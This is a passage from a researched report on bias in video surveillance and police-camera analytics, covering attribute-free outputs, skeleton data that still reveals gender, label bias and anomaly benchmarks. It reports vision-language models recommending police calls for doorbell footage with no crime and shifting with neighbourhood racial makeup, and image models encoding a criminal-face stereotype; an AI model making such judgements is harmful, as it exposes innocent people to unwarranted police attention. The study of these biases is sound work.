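| School crowdfunding, United States | A project would miss its funding goal within four months | Poverty level | Somewhat smaller |
| Schools, El Salvador | A student would not return the next year | Age relative to school grade | Somewhat smaller, with a moderate loss of precision |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | An inspector would find a violation within a year | Median income | No change |
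| Mental-health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | A person would enter jail within 12 months | Race | Slightly larger on average |

Removing attributes helped in two settings but did not close the gap completely in either. Lamba and colleagues conclude that removal does not reliably make a model fairer. The results fit the theory well, since they include both the case where other variables carry the same information and the case where losing that information does damage.

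None of the four models analyzed video, and race was the attribute removed in only one of them, the Johnson County model. The models were mostly used to offer help, so the main harm was missing someone who needed it, whereas a person on a police camera usually fears a false alarm. The data were tables of 220 to 3,465 variables, so the researchers could delete a known attribute. A vendor that only removes race from its alerts has changed less than the researchers did, so it has even less reason to expect a fairer result.

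Two of the methods in the comparison consistently removed the gaps without losing much accuracy. Both set a separate cut-off score for each group. Applying those cut-offs requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and vendors of attribute-free software promise not to record that information.

### What an attribute-free output is good for

Video analytics software can leave race, gender and age out of its output and still result in unequal treatment. This does not mean that every product treats people unequally, or that leaving these attributes out is worthless. Kilbertus thinks this approach, known as unawareness, is generally insufficient, but notes that some researchers have defended it in certain settings. An intermediate position is that unawareness is a limited safeguard, whose value depends on what the software detects and what would happen without it.

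A speed camera is close to the best case for leaving race out. Once the camera has measured a car at 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone, knowing the driver's race doesn't help determine whether the driver was speeding. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that designers can safely leave out a protected trait that adds no predictive power, so omitting race here doesn't reduce accuracy. The camera may also reduce discrimination, because an officer who can stop only one of ten speeding drivers may let race affect the choice, whereas the camera tickets all ten. The city must still decide where to put the camera, and a poor decision could burden one neighbourhood more than others.

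Plate readers used to find stolen cars have much of the same advantage, as long as the list of stolen plates is accurate. A fight alert has less of it, because both the software and the operator have to distinguish fighting from playing.

The closest example in the research literature is a prison monitoring system whose developers Noiret, Lumetzberger and Kampel interviewed for *Bias and Fairness in Computer Vision Applications of the Criminal Justice System* (2022). The system finds people in three-dimensional depth data, which does not show skin tone, and alerts staff when a movement matches a model of dangerous behaviour. Noiret and colleagues accept that depth data can help with a persistent problem in ordinary video, where software detects people with some skin tones less reliably than others. But they write that "this alone does not ensure fairness". The system might detect people of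 unusual height, weight or mobility less well, and aggressive movement may look different depending on gender, age, body type or disability. An inmate who moves in an unusual but harmless way could set off the alarm repeatedly.

The researchers foresaw these risks but did not measure how often any of them occurs. The developers had trained the system on about 85,000 frames recorded indoors at their university, and had not yet considered fairness when the interviews took place. Depth data is still a stronger protection than changing the wording of alerts.

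### What the three positions disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about what discrimination means. People who defend attribute-free outputs as neutral tend to look for a protected trait in the decision, while their critics look at who bears the burden. Barocas and Selbst describe a similar split in discrimination law theory between stopping officials from classifying people by race and stopping practices that keep disadvantaged groups down. Measurement can show whether a particular product fails by either standard, but it cannot settle which aim should come first.

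Other questions do have factual answers. Does the score for the same behaviour change with the apparent race, gender or age of the person on camera? How often does the software wrongly flag each group? If a fight alert is triggered by a bear hug, can the vendor correct that without making the software miss real fights? Someone who argues that the software is neutral should expect small differences, and a critic should be willing to say what result would be good enough.

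The intermediate position depends on a comparison with ordinary policing. A modestly biased detector could still be an improvement if it replaced more biased officers, but could make matters worse if it only added more stops. Figures for stops by group could show which had happened, but Flock did not give them for Oakland.

That leads to a practical dispute over whether anyone should record race at all. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a paradox in which a decision-maker must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment and consider them to avoid disparate impact. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers without demographic records can estimate people's groups from other information, but that a poor estimate may make the bias look larger or smaller than it is.

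## Whether a system still responds to race, gender and age it never reports

Two fight detectors can send the same alert, "possible fight, camera 214", even if one keeps data from which an engineer could work out the race and age of each man on screen and the other keeps almost none. A detector that keeps such data might still not use it to compute a score.

Researchers use two kinds of test. A recovery test checks whether anyone can predict a protected attribute from the data inside the system. A dependence test checks whether the system's decision changes when only the attribute changes. Vendors who say their software cannot discriminate are mostly making a claim about recovery, because they argue that the software has no information about race or gender to act on. Dependence matters more to someone the software has just flagged.

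### How the tests work

In a recovery test, an investigator runs the software on footage of people whose gender, for example, is already on record, and saves the data the software keeps, such as joint coordinates or a list of features. The investigator then trains a separate classifier, usually called a probe, to predict gender from that data, and measures its accuracy on people who were not in its training data. This accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if 80% of the people on camera are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time without having learned anything. A score well above a fair baseline shows that the saved data contains information about gender. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might still find it.

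In a dependence test, the investigator gives the software two versions of a clip that differ only in the attribute being tested, and compares the scores. Convincing edits are hard to make, especially in video, so researchers often collect many real clips instead, note what happens in each, and estimate statistically whether the decision still varies with skin tone among otherwise similar clips. This is less reliable, because real clips always differ in ways the researchers didn't note.

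Many networks finish with a weighted sum, which makes it easy to see how the two tests can disagree. Let $z$ be the list of features, $w$ the weights and $w \cdot z$ the score. If changing only a person's apparent gender shifts the features by $d$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot (z + d) - w \cdot z = w \cdot d$$

A probe can recover gender when $d$ is large compared with the differences among people of the same gender. The score depends on gender only when $w \cdot d$ is not zero. Suppose gender shows up mainly in shoulder width, and the detector scores only arm speed. A probe would then recover gender well, but changing a person's shoulder width would not change the score.

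A detector can also pass both tests and still treat groups unequally. The hypothetical detector that mistook bear hugs for fights would pass them, because a hug indicates almost nothing about a person's group and triggers the detector no matter who is hugging. But it would produce more false alerts for any group that hugs more often, and only a count of false alerts by group would show this.

### Gender, age and identity in a moving skeleton

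Pose-based software discards skin, faces and clothing before it scores anything, but the body positions it keeps can still be used to predict gender. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained three networks, which other researchers had built to recognise actions, to predict gender instead. Their data came from 100 people who performed everyday activities, such as wiping their face with a towel, in front of depth sensors that record 25 joints in three dimensions. The networks were right about 87% of the time on people who were not in the training data, compared with 50% for random guessing.

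The team also tested whether skeletons reveal identity, using another dataset of 40 people. The networks identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, and had the right person among their top five predictions 97% of the time.

The gender result is more relevant to neutrality than the identity result because the gender test used people who were not in the training data. In the identity test, the same 40 people appeared in the training data, filmed from other angles, so a network could learn their particular bodies without learning anything that applies to strangers. The gender result also undermines Fraunhofer's argument that its body-shape software could not be discriminatory, because Moon and colleagues' networks could predict gender from three-dimensional joint positions alone. *Motion Semantics Guided Normalizing Flow for Privacy-Preserving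 Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) still describes skeleton methods as "discarding sensitive visual attributes such as identity and facial features". That is right about faces, but hard to reconcile with an 80% identification rate.

Both datasets are easier for a probe than street footage. Volunteers performed set actions in front of depth sensors, whereas software used outside a bar has to estimate joint positions from ordinary video, often at night and with people blocking one another. Moon and colleagues did not test race or age, although their gender dataset would have suited a test of age, since half the participants were between 64 and 88 and the rest were in their twenties.

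*Combo-Gait* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to age and to rougher footage, filmed from up to a kilometre away and at steep angles. Across all distances, the model identified a person's sex correctly 91% of the time and chose the right 20-year age band, out of five, 52% of the time. Random guessing among five bands would be right 20% of the time, though always choosing the most common band might do better. The model received each person's outline and an estimate of their body shape as well as their pose, so it had more information than a stick figure contains.

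How much a system retains also depends on its design. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained only to tell people apart by their walk, using motion sensors instead of cameras. The researchers tried several kinds of probe on each model and reported the best result. On one dataset of 53 people, probes recovered gender 70% of the time from one model's features and 50% of the time from another's, which is no better than guessing. The people and sensors were the same, so the difference came from the models. Neither a reassuring result from another system nor the 87% figure alone can therefore establish how much a particular vendor's product retains.

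Replacing video cameras with other sensors does not remove the problem either. In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor, including depth cameras, thermal cameras and radar. They found that sensors with a reputation for privacy still carry a considerable risk of identification. But existing recognition methods worked poorly when trained on one recording session and tested on another. Moon and colleagues' 80% for identifying people from their skeletons may therefore be too high for somebody who comes back on another day in different clothes. Their gender figure is less doubtful in this respect, because nobody in that test was in the networks' training data.

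Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether skeletons reveal race, the attribute at the centre of most arguments about policing. The gender tests just described did not cover it. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* (2021) lists ethnic differences in gait among the least explored questions in the field, and notes that one family of gait datasets consists of Chinese participants while another is largely American. A probe that separated the two groups might be detecting differences in how the laboratories recorded them rather than in how they walk. Software that works from full images is different because skin is visible in them. Even processing meant to protect privacy may not remove such traits. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) regenerated faces from supposedly protected face-recognition data, and found that traits such as skin colour, age and gender remained visible.

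### An attempt to remove the information

Moon and colleagues also tried to remove gender and identity from their skeletons. They trained a network, $f$, to move the joints slightly, while a second network, $g$, tried to predict the private attribute from the altered skeleton. A third network, $h$, had to go on recognising the action. The first network learned to minimise

$$\text{CE}\bigl(y, h(f(x))\bigr) - \alpha\, H\bigl(g(f(x))\bigr) + \beta\, \lVert x - f(x) \rVert^2$$

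where $x$ is the original skeleton and $y$ is the true action. The first term, the cross-entropy, grows when $h$ gets the action wrong. $H$ measures how uncertain $g$ is about the private attribute, so the minus sign rewards uncertainty. The last term keeps the altered skeleton close to the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between these aims. The researchers rewarded uncertainty instead of wrong answers for a good reason. A gender classifier that is always wrong gives away as much as one that is always right, because anybody can reverse its answers.

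Accuracy in recognizing gender fell from about 87% to between 42% and 64%, depending on the networks. Accuracy in recognizing identity fell from about 80% to between 4% and 10%. Accuracy in recognizing actions stayed between 86% and 92%.

However, the classifiers in these tests were trained on original skeletons, not altered ones. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the anonymiser with some changes and trained a new classifier on its output. This classifier identified the person in 69.4% of clips, compared with 75.4% for raw skeletons, so nearly all the protection had gone. Carr and colleagues' own method did better, but they conclude that it reduces identity leakage without anonymising the data. Six classifiers trained on its output still identified the person in 26% to 49% of clips, where guessing would give 2.5%.

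They tested only identity, and gender might be easier or harder to hide. But the same weakness could affect the standard way of removing an attribute from a network's features, in which a second network is trained alongside the first to predict the attribute. If the second network's accuracy falls to chance, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that this network can't detect. A vendor that claims to have removed gender should therefore train a new probe to predict gender from the finished features and publish its accuracy.

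Defenders of attribute-free outputs can fairly reply that software can retain information about gender and age without discriminating. Software that tracks bodies closely enough to recognise a punch will probably retain something about height, build and speed, which carry information about both. If that counted as discrimination, almost all video software would fail the test, even software that treated everyone alike. The skeleton studies refute the claim that software *cannot* discriminate by gender because it has no information about it, but somebody has to examine the software's decisions to find out whether it does.

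### What three models made of 928 doorbell videos

The doorbell experiment that Ferguson cites did look at decisions. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, selected 928 videos from Ring Neighbors, an app where owners of Amazon's doorbell cameras share clips. Each video was from 2019, came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area, and showed one person. Paid annotators noted the person's activity, gender and skin tone, and whether it was day or night. In about 39% of the videos, they saw a theft or an attempted or successful break-in. In the others, the person waited at the door, walked away or talked to a resident.

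The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. They asked each question three times per video, which produced 2,784 responses per model for each question. They also looked up census figures for each neighbourhood but did not give these to the models.

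The models' answers about whether a crime was happening barely matched their answers about whether to call the police. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, and GPT-4 gave that answer ten times. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of responses. GPT-4 refused to answer most of the prompts about calling the police, and recommended a call in 20% of those it answered.

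To find out what the recommendations depended on, Jain and colleagues used linear regression, which fits an equation of this form:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{night} + \beta_2\,\text{dark skin} + \beta_3\,\text{white share} + \dots$$

Each coefficient, $\beta$, estimates how much the chance of a "yes" changes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. The equation also included the type of activity, the person's gender, and the neighbourhood's median age, home ownership, income and house prices. Asterisks in the table mark coefficients that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

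| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police recommended when annotators saw no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| Coefficient for dark skin | −0.014 | −0.059* | 0.035 |
| Coefficient for white share of residents | −0.313* | −0.156* | −0.093 |
| Coefficient for night | 0.475* | 0.372* | 0.332* |
| Share of variation explained | 37% | 25% | 10% |
| Videos in the regression | 257 | 928 | 928 |

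Skin tone made little difference. It had a statistically significant effect only for Gemini, which recommended calling the police about six percentage points less often for dark-skinned people, the opposite of the usual worry. Gemini also gave ambiguous answers about them more often, which helps explain the gap. Jain and colleagues suspect that skin tone had little effect because computer-vision researchers have given it so much attention.

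The neighbourhood mattered more. If the white share is coded from 0 to 1, GPT-4 was about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in a neighbourhood that is 75% white than in one that is 25% white. For Gemini the difference was about 8 points. Claude's coefficient has the same sign but could be due to chance.

Simple comparisons give different results from the regression. In videos without a crime, each model recommended the police at similar rates in majority-white neighbourhoods and elsewhere. In videos with a crime, Gemini recommended them more often in majority-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere (64.7% against 51.8%). One possible explanation is home ownership, which had a positive coefficient for Gemini. If more residents of majority-white neighbourhoods owned their homes, the effects of ownership and neighbourhood would partly cancel in a simple comparison,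 and the regression would separate them. The unadjusted rate reflects what residents experience, whatever its cause. The regression is better for finding out what a model responds to, but only if it includes the right factors.

The models probably also responded to details that the annotators had not recorded. The recorded factors explain between 10% and 37% of the variation in the recommendations. The rest was not simply random, since each model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time when the researchers repeated a question. Jain and colleagues mention clothing, facial expressions and objects as possible influences. GPT-4's answers about majority-white neighbourhoods referred more often to handheld devices and high-visibility vests, which suggest a delivery driver. If those videos did show more deliveries, part of the apparent effect of the neighbourhood would be an effect of visible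 work clothes.

The sample is also limited because residents chose which clips to post, and their own suspicions may have influenced their choices. GPT-4's results cover only the 257 videos for which it answered the police question at least once, and it refused more often for videos from neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. All three models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

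The study still shows that an investigator who checked only for bias against darker skin would have passed all three models and missed the association with neighbourhoods. Editing the videos would not easily give a cleaner test, because nobody can change how white a neighbourhood looks without also changing signs of income and house prices.

### Newer models and photographs of faces

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-5.2, on 1,505 cropped photographs of adult faces. Nine of their multiple-choice questions concerned law enforcement, such as whether the person looked suspicious in a public place or likely posed a security threat. No one can answer eight of these questions from a face, so the correct response was "cannot tell". The ninth asked whether there was any object that someone could mistake for a weapon, and the correct response was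 "no".

Averaged over the models, the rate of damaging answers such as "criminal" or "suspect" differed by 2.1 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates, by 1.8 points between men and women, and by 1.2 points between age groups. These differences are small, and Khazaie and colleagues did not test whether they were larger than chance would produce. But if software answered such a question about 10,000 passers-by from each of two groups, a gap of 2.1 points would mean 210 more people flagged in one group than in the other.

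A gap of less than one percentage point can also be a large relative difference. On the health questions in the same study, a model called InternVL3 gave damaging answers for 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people, so the rate was nine times as high for Black people.

The models' more common fault was judging people from their faces at all. GPT-5.2 responded correctly to 86% of the law-enforcement questions, and Llama 3.2 to 7%. Across all subjects, Llama 3.2 assigned a role or status in 99% of cases where the photograph could not support one, at almost the same rate for every group. It would therefore look fair in a strict comparison between groups, even though it would be unsuitable for choosing whom the police should question.

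The photographs in *FairLens* show different people, so some of the gaps may come from expression or lighting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, came closer to changing only race and gender. They took 48 photographs of people at work and used an image model to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five racial appearances and two genders. They instructed the model to keep the clothes, pose, background and expression the same. The edits mostly worked, but about 12% of the versions had a different expression from most of the others in their set.

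In the task closest to policing, the models compared two versions side by side and chose the person they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. They tended to pick the woman, but their preferences between races varied by model. Over all pairs of race and gender groups, the average split ranged from about 68/32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79/21 for Qwen.

This is weak evidence about threat alerts. The prompt told the models to imitate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements were stereotypes, so a model could choose the woman by correctly predicting what the public would say. The prompt also forced a choice, and a very slight preference can decide every forced choice in the same direction. An alert system raises an alert only when a score passes a threshold, so a slight preference would matter much less there unless many scores were close to the threshold.

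The same team's salary tests are more convincing because they contained no instruction to imitate stereotypes. The researchers gave each model an occupation, a short biography and one of the edited portraits, and asked for a salary. Changing only the face could change the amount, though the size and direction of the effect varied with the model and the occupation. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned race or gender. Recent models can therefore depend on attributes they do not report, at least when asked to suggest a salary.

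A model can refuse to state an attribute and still produce pictures that depend on it. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used AI-generated faces and image models from OpenAI and Google. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, both models refused over 90% of the time. When asked to make a face look gay or straight, Google's model almost always complied and OpenAI's usually did. Classifiers then told the two kinds of picture apart 83% to 88% of the time.

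The researchers repeated the exercise with criminal records. Both models carried out more than 97% of requests to make a face look like someone with or without a record, and a classifier told the two sets of pictures apart 71% to 87% of the time. When both sets came from the same kind of request, the classifier did no better than guessing. The models have evidently learned a visual stereotype of a criminal. But the experiment tested how they draw faces, not whether they would flag a real person who resembled the stereotype. It also does not link the stereotype to race, because the researchers requested the same four racial appearances with and without a record.

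### From a portrait to a street camera

A camera on a pole films people from above and often from far away, so a face may cover only a few pixels. Race and gender might therefore influence a model less than they do in a cropped portrait. Video also shows what people are doing. Facial appearance is less relevant to detecting whether someone is climbing a fence than to judging whether someone looks suspicious, so results on the second task should not count as evidence against a product that performs only the first.

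But street video also shows things that a portrait leaves out, such as clothing, companions, the time of day and background buildings. Cropping a photograph removes most of these, and editing only the face holds them constant. In the doorbell videos, the surroundings seemed to matter when skin tone did not, and darkness raised the chance of a police recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points. Small gaps in tests on faces are therefore only mildly reassuring about street video.

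Direct evidence on surveillance is scarce. *VESSI* (2026), which presents a surveillance system with a step for evaluating threats, calls the use of vision-language models for real-world surveillance "limited and underexplored". The doorbell study is still informative despite its age because it used real footage and a question that a security product might plausibly include.

A police department could test a fight detector by hiring actors of different races, genders and ages to repeat the same shove under the same camera, then comparing the scores. The shoves would vary a little, so the test would need many repetitions. Skeleton models should be easier to test. An investigator could take one recorded movement, change the width of the shoulders and hips and the length of the limbs while keeping the joint angles the same, and run the scoring model again. If the score for an ordinary walk rose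 when the figure was given the proportions of an older woman, the model would be responding to body proportions rather than movement.

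## Biased training data and labels

If a fight detector scores the same shove higher for people with one body type or skin tone, the cause is often its training clips. The clips may show too few people from one group, the people who labeled the clips may have judged one group more harshly, or an object may happen to appear more often with one group than with another. Each problem needs a different fix, so a vendor that has fixed one may still have the others.

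### How each fault gets into a detector

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all the clips. If $P(a)$ is the share of clips that show group $a$ and $L_a$ is the average error on those clips, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = \sum_a P(a)\,L_a$$

Under-representation in the training data can leave a detector inaccurate for a small group. Suppose wheelchair users appear in one training clip in 100. Getting half of those clips wrong adds only half a percentage point to the detector's overall error rate, so training does little to correct the errors. Under-representation does not always cause harm, because what the detector learns from other people may carry over to the smaller group, as with a punch, which looks much the same whoever throws it.

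Label bias is systematic error, tilted against one group, in the examples from which a model learns. Suppose annotators correctly mark harmless shoving between members of group A, but mark 20% of the harmless shoving in group B as a fight. If $g$ is that 20%, a detector that learns its labels perfectly will learn

$$P(\text{marked "fight"} \mid x) = P(\text{fight} \mid x) + g\,P(\text{no fight, group } B \mid x)$$

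where $x$ is what the detector receives from the clip. The last term shows why proxies matter here. If half of the harmless shoves show group B and $x$ contains no information about groups, the detector adds 10 percentage points to the score of every harmless shove. If $x$ reveals the group completely, it adds 20 points for group B and nothing for group A.

Stick figures remove many proxies, but neural networks can still predict gender from them fairly well, so a model trained on stick figures could reproduce gender bias in its labels. The labels may also depend on people's skin and clothes, which the model never receives, if annotators watch the ordinary video before software turns it into stick figures.

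A network can learn an accidental association between skin tone and guns even if no annotator is prejudiced. If the training pictures show guns mostly in dark-skinned hands and thermometers mostly in light-skinned ones, the network can lower its error by using skin tone as evidence of a gun.

Google Vision, an image-labelling service, made a mistake of this kind in 2020. It labelled a thermometer "gun" in a photograph of a dark-skinned person, but labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device" (Kayser-Bril, 2020, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*). When someone put a light overlay on the dark hand, the label changed to "tool". This was a small dependence test, since the object and the grip stayed the same.

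Google apologised and changed the system. It said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone", and that it had adjusted the confidence scores. Kayser-Bril later reported in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that the service now returns "gun" only with high certainty. A stricter threshold should reduce false gun labels for everyone, but it doesn't remove an association from the network. Google had made a cruder repair after Google Photos labelled dark-skinned people "gorillas" in 2015. It stopped returning that label, even for pictures of gorillas.

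The two thermometer images show that the label could depend on skin tone, but not how often this happened or why. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Kayser-Bril that most such errors probably come from the training data, which workers often annotate for a few cents a task, with strong incentives to finish quickly. In a later article, Kayser-Bril listed too few Black people in the training images, racist tagging and the design of the model as possible causes, and wrote that nobody can tell which is responsible without an independent audit.

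### What happened when researchers damaged the data on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the first two faults by creating them deliberately. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept everyone but flipped some of the group's labels, for example from "will not reoffend" to "will reoffend". They left the test data unaltered because flipped labels there could have hidden the models' errors.

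The main measure was the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. A positive label usually meant something favourable, such as a high income or no new offence, but in the medical data it meant a condition that needed attention. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the undamaged data. The last column shows how well the remaining data predicted the protected attribute, measured by AUC (guessing scores 50%).

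| Prediction and attribute | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 8 | 21* | 21* | 55* | 93% |
| Income, marital status | 36 | 29* | 43* | 63* | 99% |
| Reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |
| Violent crime in a community, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67* | 98% |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
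| Credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* | 79% |
| Chest disease, gender | 1 | 6* | 9* | 48* | 99.8% |
| Skin condition, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16* | 28* | 89% |

Removing members of a group from the training data usually made little difference. In the income data, the gap was still 9 points after the researchers removed 80% of the women, and it reached 21 points only when they removed all of them. Changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable did as much damage as removing every woman.

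Flipped labels widened the gap most where the other data strongly predicted group membership. With weak proxies, as in the reoffending and employment data, the model could not easily distinguish the group whose labels the researchers had flipped, so it also began to miss favourable cases in the advantaged group. The gap stayed small only because the errors affected both groups. In the data on income and gender, flipped labels had less effect on the gap once the researchers removed the strongest proxies.

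When some labels were biased, adding more data from the disadvantaged group did not reliably help. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the training data excluded the group than when it included it. The evidence is weak, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation over repeated runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first.

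None of the seven datasets was surveillance video, so the results may not apply to fight detection. The researchers flipped favourable labels at random, whereas annotators of street footage probably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous scenes. The reoffending data come closest to a police decision about an individual, and flipping labels in those data had no significant effect on the gap.

Under-representation appears to matter more in face detection than in Ceccon's tables. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained detectors with one ethnic group left out. Leaving out Black faces increased the disparity more than leaving out Asian, Indian or white faces. One possible reason for the difference from Ceccon's results is that a link between education and income learned from one sex may also hold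 for the other, while a detector has to learn what a face looks like from the faces in its training data. Software for police cameras has to find a person before it can judge what the person is doing, so missing groups may matter more when it detects people than when it scores an action such as a punch.

### What a diverse or rebalanced dataset can fix

The usual remedy for under-representation is to rebalance the data by collecting more clips of the missing group, copying existing ones or giving them more weight. This increases $P(a)$ in the equation for total error but leaves the labels unchanged. If annotators wrongly mark 20% of group B's harmless shoves as fights, doubling the number of group B clips also doubles the number of wrong labels. A detector that cannot tell the groups apart would then add about 13 points to every harmless shove instead of 10, because two thirds of the harmless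 shoves would come from group B.

Rebalancing also requires demographic labels for the people in the footage. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that most such labels in image datasets record annotators' impressions, not how the people pictured describe themselves. These labels may be good enough to show that a dataset has hardly any dark-skinned people in it, but they are a poor basis for fine comparisons.

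BriefCam told Kayser-Bril that its training samples are diverse. Even if they are, annotators may not have judged the people in them by the same standard. Fraunhofer and the municipality of Etterbek gave Kayser-Bril no details of their training data, and Avigilon declined to comment.

A vendor could check the labels by turning a sample of its "fight" and "no fight" clips into stick figures, having new annotators label them, and comparing the two sets of labels for each group. If the share marked "fight" fell much more for one group once its skin and clothes were hidden, the original labels would be suspect. The test would miss some real violence, since a stick figure doesn't show a knife, but it would be more informative than measuring accuracy against the original labels. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias can go unnoticed when the training and test data share it, because a model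 that repeats the annotators' mistakes is then scored as correct.

### How anomaly detectors treat rare people

An anomaly detector that learns only from ordinary footage needs no clips marked "fight", so it avoids one source of label bias. It can still treat groups unequally. Detectors that score a scene by how badly they reconstruct it often use an autoencoder, which squeezes each picture or clip, $x$, into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from that list:

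$$s(x) = \lVert x - \text{decode}(\text{encode}(x)) \rVert^2$$

The list is too short to hold every detail, so training fits it mainly to common patterns. As a result, the model may rebuild a man walking with two crutches badly and give him a high score, even though he is only crossing the road.

Rarity alone doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag a group more often. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) ran two kinds of anomaly detector, one of them an autoencoder, on 63,233 photographs of faces with 111 tags, such as "bald", "male" and "wearing hat". For each tag, they compared how often each detector flagged people with and without the tag. In over 70% of the 222 combinations of tag and detector, the two rates differed by less than a factor of 1.2.

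The exceptions could be large. On celebrity photographs, the autoencoder flagged people with beards more than three times as often as people without them, while the other detector flagged them about 1.3 times as often. On a more varied set of faces, neither detector treated people with beards very differently. Fewer than 2% of groups, including people tagged as overweight, fared badly under every detector and dataset.

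Livanos and Davidson then tested four explanations for what these groups had in common. A group's rarity was the weakest, and how hard its pictures were to reconstruct was the strongest. Bald people made up about 2% of the celebrity photographs, yet the autoencoder flagged them at nearly the same rate as everyone else. People tagged "chubby" made up about 6%, but their rate differed from everyone else's by a factor of three. Variation in irrelevant features also mattered. For example, hats vary a lot, so pictures of a group that often wears them are harder to reconstruct.

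These figures come from still photographs of faces, so they tell us little about how often a street camera would flag anybody. But the explanation for them applies reasonably well to street cameras. Wheelchair users are likely to get a high score because they are rare on most streets and because a model trained on walkers has not learned to rebuild the way they move.

### Who counts as abnormal in the benchmarks

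One of the field's main benchmarks, UCSD Pedestrian, labels wheelchair users as anomalies. The footage comes from fixed cameras above walkways, and *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) lists "biker", "skater", "cart" and "wheelchair" among the dataset's types of anomaly. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) also lists people in wheelchairs among the common ones. A detector therefore improves its AUC, the measure researchers usually use to rank these systems, by giving wheelchair users higher anomaly scores than walkers.

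A wheelchair is a convenient example for research on whether software can notice a departure from walking, and its use in the benchmark does not necessarily imply that wheelchairs are suspicious. The problem arises when a vendor reports the AUC as evidence that a product finds threats. Vendors usually promise to leave out race, gender and age, but not disability. Because disability becomes more common with age, older people may still trigger alerts about unusual movement more often, even if the software does not use age.

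Other common benchmarks mix harmless and violent events. ShanghaiTech, filmed on a university campus, includes chasing and brawling, which earlier datasets lacked, according to SVIP Lab's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*. Avenue, an older dataset, includes people throwing objects, loitering and running. *Context-aware Video Anomaly Detection in Long-Term Datasets* (2024) notes that ShanghaiTech, Avenue and one of the UCSD datasets all treat walking as normal and actions such as cycling, running or dropping a bag as anomalies.

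A campus dataset probably contains mostly young adults and few people with walking frames, limps or tremors, though this has not been measured. A model that learned normal movement from it might score an old man's shuffle as unusual. To find out, a tester would have to film people with different gaits doing ordinary things and compare how often the model flagged each group.

UCF-Crime contains surveillance clips of crimes alongside ordinary footage, and each training video has a single label that does not mark when the crime happens. According to Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, training on such labels involves treating each video as a bag of short segments and assuming that at least one segment in an abnormal video is abnormal. The model then learns to identify which. It could therefore treat anything more common in the crime videos than in the ordinary ones, such as a hooded top or a shop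 counter, as evidence of crime. Finding out whether this could include skin tone would require counting how often people of each skin tone appear in both groups of videos.

Developers can change what a model treats as normal by adding footage to its training data. The 2024 context-aware paper moved three test videos containing cyclists into the training data to create a "Biker Day", on which the benchmark counts cyclists as normal. A vendor could do the same for wheelchairs and walking frames. But a product that learns from each scene, as Avigilon's does over a week or two, may record no wheelchair users in that time and would then need footage of them from elsewhere.

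### When police records feed the next model

Bias in training data can grow if a system's own output becomes part of the data. The best-known studies of this effect are about predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested an algorithm published by PredPol on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. PredPol's founders had described the algorithm as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of Oakland.

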